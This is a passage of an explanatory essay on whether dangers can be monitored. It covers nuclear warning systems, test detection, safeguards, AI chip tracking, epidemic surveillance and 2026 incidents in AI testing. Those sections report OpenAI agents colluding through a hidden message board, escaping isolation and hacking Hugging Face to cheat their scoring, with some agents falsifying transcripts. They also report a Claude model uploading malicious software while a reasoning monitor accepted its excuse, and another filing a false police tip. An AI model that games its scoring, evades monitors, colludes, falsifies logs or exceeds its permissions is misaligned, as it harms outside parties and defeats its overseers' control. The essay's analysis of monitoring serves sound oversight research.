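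The two sides disagree less than it seems. Some Soviet air units did go on unusual alert, as even the CIA conceded in its reply to Perroots. There is much less evidence that anyone in Moscow was about to order an attack, although the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Miles's account is hard to reconcile with the board's statement that the computer model had been running since 1979 and sent the Politburo monthly reports. The model may have been working while the larger system of indicators was not. If Miles is right, RYaN did not nearly cause a war, but it also gave no useful warning in ten years of work.

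American intelligence analysts misread the situation too. In two official estimates in 1984, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The board mainly criticized them for settling on one explanation without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Dismissing real fear as propaganda could have led the United States to hold more provocative exercises, while the opposite mistake would have done little harm. In November 1983, Perroots had seen the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. The board thought his advice was correct, but that he and his colleagues had acted on instinct because nobody had told them what Soviet leaders might be thinking.

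### A chip, a test program and some clouds

Each side also watched for missiles already in flight. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, explains the American system. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars on the ground then track the missile. A fault or a natural event is unlikely to produce both signals at once, so each can be used to check the other.

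The satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up many other signals. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences, about seven a day, to discuss unusual signals or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 about possible threats. Four times they went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders, but they never reached the last stage, which brings in the president.

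The four alarms had unrelated causes. On 3 October 1979, radar signals from a falling rocket body looked like a missile fired from a submarine. William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, got a call at four in the morning and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine for training, and the projected path of one looked threatening.

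The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more frightening. Warning screens showed 1,400 missiles on their way, according to a summary by the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that a technician had loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack had passed from a test into the live displays, and the commander of NORAD, the North American warning centre, admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly what had happened. Officers were sceptical partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm and the radar stations reported no missiles.

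On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon decided the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The alarm recurred three days later, when engineers ran the same equipment to find the fault. In one of the June alarms, the bombers stayed on alert for 17 minutes, according to a Pentagon record at the National Security Archive.

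GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* reports that NORAD then removed the missile numbers from its test messages and built a separate site for testing software. These sensible repairs addressed the previous failure, but the next one could be different. In 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events were still occurring.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the destruction of the airliner. A new satellite system reported five American missiles because sunlight reflected from high clouds had produced a signal like the heat of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and did not report an attack, as The Conversation recounts. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to begin a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them.

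Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted differently if the same fault had occurred during a crisis or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test. Both views can be right, because human judgement worked each time but rested partly on the belief that an attack was unlikely, and that belief would be weakest in a crisis. False alarms may also teach officers to distrust their screens, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers would recognize a real attack if it began with garbled data.

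### Why the number of minutes matters

In 1983 Soviet satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States, and ground radars about 13. Waiting for the radars to confirm a satellite warning therefore took about 17 minutes. The advisory board estimated that Soviet leaders would then usually have no more than ten minutes to decide on a response.

The new Pershing II missiles threatened to remove even that. Soviet planners calculated that a Pershing could reach Moscow about eight minutes after they detected it. They had to plan for this, although they had overestimated the missile's range and it could not have reached Moscow from West Germany.

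A false alarm usually falls apart as people check it, so the danger depends on how long they can wait. Suppose that the time needed to expose a false alarm varies, with an average of three minutes, and that the chance of exposing it is the same in every minute that it survives. The probability that it is still unexposed after *t* minutes is then

*P* = e^(−*t*/3).

If leaders had ten minutes to decide, about 4 per cent of false alarms would not be recognised as false in time. Cutting the time to three minutes would raise that share roughly tenfold, to 37 per cent, even if the sensors were just as accurate.

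Early warning systems may have deterred an attack, because an attacker gains less from surprise if the other side's bombers can leave the ground in time. A 1980 Pentagon memorandum at the National Security Archive states that bombers must go on higher alert after any warning, however unlikely it seems. This is tolerable because crews can shut down their engines and commanders can call back a bomber in flight, whereas nobody can call back a ballistic missile. But the other side can see even a reversible precaution, and neither government could be sure that its own precautions would not set off an alarm in the other's system. After the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

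### Listening for nuclear explosions

Monitoring has a better record at detecting physical events. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, has not entered into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. But its organization, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network to detect tests. Seismic stations record ground shaking, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and other instruments detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

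Scientists can work out where a shock began by comparing when its waves reached several stations. The shape of the waves helps to distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compression waves. An earthquake occurs when two sides of a fault slide past each other, which produces relatively more shear and surface waves. These signals don't prove that an explosion was nuclear, so scientists also look for radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground and drift for thousands of kilometres.

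North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests, and the network detected all of them. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The network was far from complete, but more than 20 seismic stations picked up the explosion, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada found traces of xenon. The stations found no xenon after the 2009 test, though the seismic evidence left little doubt. After the 2013 test, it took 55 days for a station in Japan to detect xenon.

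The CTBTO says its network can detect explosions equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the current dispute concerns smaller ones. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China denied it. The CTBTO said that its network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that it could not determine their cause from these data alone.

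American officials cited an event of magnitude 2.75. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to only about 5 tonnes. But a tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70. The same magnitude could therefore come from a muffled explosion of nearly 400 tonnes, or from no explosion at all. Inspectors on the ground might settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

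A state can learn something from nuclear tests too small to detect, but it would have difficulty developing a large modern weapon with such tests alone. The more serious limitation for preventing nuclear war is that detecting North Korea's tests did not stop it from building a bomb.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect early when a state diverts material that it could use in a weapon. The agency measures this material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

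The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material is separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if it is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it needs further enrichment. These goals are not always fast enough, since the agency estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days.

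Inspectors compare what a plant should contain with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors can check for missing material fairly easily at a power station, because they can count the fuel assemblies. At a plant that dissolves spent fuel, they have to measure liquids and powders, and every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a diversion, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the diversion has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 263 kilograms, which is enough for more than 30 bombs. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and more frequent measurements, which can reveal that somebody moved material even when the loss does not show up in the annual accounts.

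Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium at other sites, and even in buildings at the Tuwaitha research centre that the inspectors did not visit. They discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the United Nations gave them much wider powers. In the terms used earlier, the recognition link worked well, but most of the danger was outside what the IAEA watched. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test surfaces for tiny particles that can reveal undeclared work, but states can decline to join it.

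Iran shows how quickly such knowledge can disappear. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked in June 2025. That stock contained some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The United States then bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In November 2025, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the stock, although its standards call for monthly checks. Satellite images of a blocked tunnel can't show how many containers are behind it. Even if inspectors return and find most of the material, they will have to work out what happened to it while nobody was measuring it.

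### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required both to report regularly where their missiles and bombers were. Much of this monitoring ended before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

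Each country can still use satellites to count missile silos, submarines and bombers. The 1988 agreement to announce launches of long-range missiles and the hotline between the two governments do not depend on New START. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. If a country has 400 missiles that can each carry up to three, its rival knows only that they hold between 400 and 1,200. Under the treaty, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Without that check, cautious planners may assume the higher number and build more weapons of their own, which gives the other side a reason to do the same.

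### Where monitoring has worked

| What governments monitor | What observers look for | Where they look | Cooperation needed | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Shock waves, xenon | Mostly a few test sites | None from the tester | Days or weeks |
| Declared nuclear material | Measured quantities | Known plants | Access for inspectors | Weeks to a year |
| Warheads under New START | Countable objects | Known bases | Access for inspectors | Days or months |
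| Missiles in flight | Heat, radar echoes | Known silos, but also oceans | None | Minutes |
| Intention to attack (RYaN) | Hundreds of indirect signs | A whole society | None | Months, but with no decisive check |

Monitoring worked best when observers had a distinctive signal, few places to watch and enough time to resolve doubts. Operators of missile warning systems have a fairly distinctive signal but very little time. RYaN's officers had years, but nothing they could observe could have shown that the United States did not intend to attack. Treaties helped by making such observations possible. Once both sides had agreed on what a base should contain, inspectors could check whether it contained anything else.

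Watching rival states probably made nuclear war somewhat less likely, because governments that know the size of a rival's arsenal have less reason to prepare for the worst. Nobody can prove this, since the same governments also feared retaliation. An engineered pathogen would be much harder to monitor, because a small group could make it in an ordinary building and would be unlikely to invite inspectors. Relying on cooperation also weakens nuclear monitoring. Iran stopped cooperating after it was attacked, and Russia suspended New START during its war in Ukraine, so inspections ended when mistrust was high and accurate information would have been most useful. Some monitoring works without the watched state's cooperation. Seismic stations in other countries recorded North Korea's nuclear tests, even though North Korea never signed the test-ban treaty.

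## Can AI development and AI systems be watched closely enough?

A government worried about dangerous AI could watch the chips AI runs on, the projects that train new models, or the behaviour of running models. Inspectors can count chips, much as they count fuel assemblies at a nuclear power station. To monitor training, they would also have to find out what the chips are computing. A running model's behaviour is easy to record but hard to interpret.

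### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Companies train leading AI models on at least tens of thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. The few firms that can supply these chips are chokepoints, like the suppliers of synthetic DNA. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

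The electricity use is also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A data centre with 100,000 of them would draw about 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use, and would give off nearly all of it as heat.

These advantages apply to training a new model. A finished model is a file that somebody can steal or copy, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it did.

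### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a detailed proposal for overseeing AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It combines six largely independent ways of checking. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. In outline, the scheme would work like this:

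1. Each country declares its large AI data centres. Inspectors compare the buildings with their plans to make sure that no hidden room holds extra chips, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.
2. Cameras watch the declared chips, so that nobody can remove them or tamper with the monitoring equipment.
3. The chips, or the devices attached to them, record evidence of what they compute. The operator declares what the work was, and inspectors rerun samples of it to see whether the results match.
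4. Inspectors search for undeclared data centres using suppliers' records, satellite images, tips from employees and visits to suspicious sites.

Random checks work well at sites that inspectors already know about. If an operator secretly uses 10 per cent of its chips for forbidden training, inspectors who examine 30 chips at random have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one that was misused (1 − 0.9³⁰). That chance is about the same whether the site has 1,000 chips or 100,000, but the method depends on each examination reliably exposing a violation.

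Finding undeclared sites is much harder, as it was in Iraq before 1991. The proposal acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspectors may therefore have to check sites with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which would make the job much larger. It also estimates that the more effective methods would take at least two years to develop. If engineers started today, they would finish after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

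### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how well a government can keep track of them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). The estimate is very uncertain, since the higher figure is more than five times the lower one, but even the lower figure would fill almost three data centres of 100,000 chips each.

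Physical inspections have not always helped. US prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the men allegedly diverted servers worth more than $510 million to China and set up dummy servers, with Supermicro's labels and boxes, to show inspectors.

Enforcement has also been slow. In 2024, the US Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Department agents inspected the company in June 2025, and the government announced a criminal investigation in November 2026. The announcement included no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. It mentioned 17 people charged in six investigations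 for allegedly smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine more people over 130 servers and described an Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

At roughly 35,000 dollars per chip, including its share of the server, Epoch's range comes to between 10 and 56 billion dollars. The American investigations may have uncovered a good part of the smuggling if the lower figure is right, but probably only a small part if the higher one is.

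This record may make chip tracking look harder than it would be under a treaty. China never agreed to the American restrictions, and sellers mostly did not track chips after delivery. Engineers have proposed chips that can prove roughly where they are by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A dummy server could not answer the message. However, this method would not locate already smuggled chips that lack the feature.

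### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Data centres that share computing work are counted together, and suppliers must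 keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability that the chips will be used this way, and the rule also covers training a model on a Chinese company's behalf (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

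The rule is too new to have a track record, and data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule's main weakness is that it relies on data centres knowing who their customers are. A company that hid its owners could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at every one. Five such contracts would give it 3,500 chips, but it would need more than 140 to reach 100,000, and somebody would probably notice that many.

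The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department now maintains that a 2023 rule already banned such rentals, which would mean it let a banned business grow openly for three years.

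### When the same model needs fewer chips

Better algorithms make any fixed limit on computing power less useful over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If training a dangerous model takes *N* chips today, then after *t* months it takes

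*N* × 2^(−*t*/8).

If the trend continued, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 35,000 in a year, 4,400 in three years and 550 in five. The last figure is below the limit in the American rule. Each halving could plausibly take anywhere from roughly 5 to 14 months, and the trend could slow down.

Monitoring large data centres would still reveal who was training the most powerful models, because leading companies use more computing power as well as better algorithms. But a model that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when a much smaller group can train it. Inspectors could lower the computing limit above which they monitor each year, but they would then have to monitor many more harmless data centres, and violations would make up a smaller share of what they checked. Monitoring hardware would therefore work only temporarily, probably for a few years at any given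 level of capability.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Companies can monitor their own AI systems much more closely than governments can monitor chips, since a company can record every word its model writes and every command it runs. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. It had turned off some safeguards for the test, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

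Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board on one of OpenAI's servers, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's software would score them, so that they could cheat.

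OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff and security software had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages on an internal server and used it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, a team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
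| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | After an alarm, staff found the message board but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | After another alarm, staff found the break-in, took the server offline and blocked the known flaws |
| 8–13 July | Made a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know about the attack |
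| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | After a third alarm, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were involved. By then, 55 days had passed since an OpenAI team first saw the message board. In terms of the four-link chain, OpenAI's monitoring covered the danger, but people did not recognize it in time. Even after the second alarm, security leaders did not understand how significant the message board was. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to a faster response. It also says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, which suggests that the company could have caught it with tools it already had.

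Most of the records were accurate, but Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read the transcripts of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify them. An investigator cannot assume that a log is accurate if the system it describes can change it.

### Too many transcripts for people to read

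The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quote an example in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent description. The AI that summarized the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. Most of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack.

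Some of the same readers complained that OpenAI had limited the investigation mostly to one week, could remove confidential information from the report, and had not let the investigators run the model that had done most of the damage. Wijk and colleagues reply that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which would have taken one person about 770 working years at ten minutes per transcript. The search found the same four incidents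 and no others as serious.

AI reviewers make such searches possible, but they can share the mistakes of the systems they review. In the worst of the four incidents, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public website while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed this because it accepted the model's explanation. Other monitors did better, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but its engineers built them after learning what to look for.

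### A false tip that two organizations had on file

On 18 July 2026, a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model claimed on the police form to have seen someone who matched the description.

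Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. It found the tip while reviewing transcripts, first from hacking tests and later from other kinds of test, according to *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (ITmedia, 2026). The police had not known about the tip either, and it had never reached an investigator. They found it marked as spam in the website's records, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026).

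Both organizations therefore had a record of the tip for more than two months without noticing what it was. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm was slight, and a company has less reason to watch a routine web test than a hacking test. But the case shows how hard it is to decide in advance what to look for. Filling in a form is ordinary behaviour, so software that searched for break-ins would not be expected to flag it.

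### Were these ordinary security failures?

Sceptics can explain most of these events without supposing that AI is especially hard to control. OpenAI gave many agents the same password to a shared server, and its staff let a test continue after an alarm. One commenter on the METR investigation blames the hacking test, in which an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. Agents that can't succeed honestly have a strong incentive to cheat. In Anthropic's four incidents, somebody had mistakenly left the test systems connected to the internet, and the models were told they had no access.

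Anthropic at first took a similar view. In July it described the three incidents known at the time as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation. When its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence.

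The sceptics are right that better security would have prevented these incidents, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its own. The models were also pursuing their assigned tasks rather than a secret plan. But the delay in detecting the incidents matters more than their cause for judging whether monitoring works, because companies will keep making ordinary mistakes and monitoring is supposed to catch the consequences.

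### Predicting a smarter system

Monitoring may become harder as AI systems become more capable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. A person who could predict every decision the system makes could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

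This argument concerns individual decisions, and people can often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. In chess, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If a chess program is rated 800 points above a grandmaster, it should score about 0.99. The grandmaster cannot predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing.

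Predicting the result is enough in chess because the rules forbid harmful moves, but real tasks have no such guarantee. Before OpenAI's test, anyone could have predicted that the agents would try to get a high score, but the harm came from how they tried to get it. A company that relies on predicting results would also have to know what its system is really trying to achieve and limit the methods it can use.

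However, a monitor can examine each action that an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones without having to predict every action in advance. Someone who could not have planned the attack on Hugging Face could still see that an agent was about to use another person's password. Recognizing danger is much harder when each action looks harmless and only the combination is dangerous, or when the reviewer doesn't understand what an action would do.

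### Can one program check every other program?

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue from the halting problem that perfect checking is impossible. The halting problem is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

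No safety checker can always correctly determine whether a program will harm people, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. For any harmless program *Q*, someone could write a program *P* that runs *Q* and then does something harmful if *Q* stops. *P* is harmful exactly when *Q* stops, so running the checker on *P* would reveal whether *Q* stops.

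The proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". A cautious company could refuse to run any program that gets this answer. Such a checker would reject some safe programs but never approve a dangerous one. The proof also doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. For example, a program that must shut down after a million steps will certainly stop. Engineers can also write software in ways that make it easier to check.

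Developers have proved mathematically that some complicated programs work correctly. For example, the developers of CompCert, a compiler, proved that it correctly translates code into instructions for a machine. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other compilers on huge numbers of randomly generated programs. They found errors in every other compiler but none in the parts of CompCert that the proof covered.

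The practical obstacles to proving an AI model safe are much greater than the theoretical one. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything a model might do, and a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Engineers can more realistically prove things about the ordinary software around the model, such as the server through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. Proving that this server had no such flaw would have blocked that route, but would not have helped staff understand the alarm in June.

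## Does an early warning mean that the danger can be controlled?

OpenAI's staff saw two alarms before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the break-in still happened. Epidemics offer far more evidence about how much a warning helps, because health officials have fought many of them, sometimes with weeks of notice and sometimes with none.

### What two weeks are worth

An epidemic that nobody is controlling grows roughly exponentially at first. If *N*₀ people have caught the disease when officials learn of it, and the number doubles every *d* days, then after *T* days it will be

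*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*).

If cases double every three days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about 25 (2^(14/3)). A government that acts two weeks earlier faces 400 cases instead of 10,000.

The real gain from acting earlier can be smaller. In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (2020), Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 86 per cent fewer cases by the end of February 2020 if it had imposed its restrictions two weeks earlier. This sevenfold reduction matches two weeks of growth with cases doubling about every five days.

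The value of a warning also depends on what its recipients can do. Suppose a city's contact tracers can follow up 1,000 infected people. If they learn of an outbreak at 100 infections and the number doubles every three days, they have ten days before it exceeds their capacity. If they learn of it at 10,000, tracing alone can no longer stop it, though the city can still close schools or prepare its hospitals.

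### How finding cases ended smallpox

When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, it planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in every affected country. In December 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine to reach that many people in eastern Nigeria. He asked missionaries with radios which villages had cases, then vaccinated people there and in places where the infection was likely to spread next. The outbreak ended although much of the population remained unvaccinated.

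The campaign adopted this method widely. In India, more than 100,000 workers searched house to house, showed people pictures of the rash and offered rewards for reporting a case. Other teams then vaccinated everyone around each patient. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

The searches worked because a team that found a case knew exactly what to do and had the vaccine to do it. Smallpox also suited the method unusually well. The rash was easy to recognize, no animal carried the virus, patients rarely infected others before they felt ill, and the vaccine could protect people even a few days after exposure. A new virus may differ in all of these ways.

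### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google tried to detect flu faster by using its search records. Its researchers compared 50 million common search terms with US data on doctor visits and picked the 45 that fit best. The official figures took a week or two to appear, while Google could produce an estimate within about a day.

The system, called Google Flu Trends, underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the official figures showed. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

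With 50 million search terms to match against only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to fit by chance. The researchers had to remove searches about high-school basketball because its season coincides with flu season. News reports about flu also lead healthy people to search for symptoms, and Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related terms, had altered what people typed.

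A simple projection from official figures a few weeks old was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Combining the two was more accurate still, so the search data contained useful information. Google's mistake was to use the fast, indirect search data without continually correcting them against the slower, more reliable official figures.

### The first alerts about COVID-19

Flu returns every year, so researchers could at least compare Google's estimates with data from earlier winters. COVID-19 was new, but the first public alert about it came quickly.

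| Date | Event | Days since the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Notices about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan leak, and disease-monitoring services pick them up | 0 |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 12 |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people | 21 |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | 24 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 31 |
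| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 72 |

Automated systems that scan news and official notices flagged the outbreak within about a day of the leak. But on 3 January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who had warned colleagues, and for more than two weeks afterwards officials kept saying there was no clear evidence of spread between people. If infections were doubling every five days, they grew about 18-fold between the first alert and 20 January, when officials confirmed that the disease was spreading between people.

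Other governments had the same information and used it differently. South Korea and the United States confirmed their first cases at almost the same time, around 20 January. Within a week South Korean officials had asked companies to make tests, and in early February they approved the first one under an emergency law passed after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus. In the United States the government's own test was faulty, and regulators did not let most other laboratories use theirs until 29 February. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 900 people in South Korea and about 350,000 in the United States, or about 60 times as many per person. Testing explains only part of this difference, but both countries had warning.

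Even after the genome of the COVID-19 virus was public, Moderna's vaccine took eleven months to be authorized. The company settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after the genome appeared, but it then had to test the vaccine on people and manufacture it, so American regulators did not authorize it until 18 December. Better surveillance could have brought that date forward only by the few weeks that passed before the genome was public.

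### What sewage can reveal, and at what cost

Since the pandemic, several countries have built systems that could detect the next virus before patients reach a doctor. Infected people shed viruses into sewage, and most programmes test it for a short list of known ones. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect a virus nobody has seen before. But human viruses account for only about one in 10,000 of the sequences in wastewater, so finding a rare one requires reading an enormous number of sequences.

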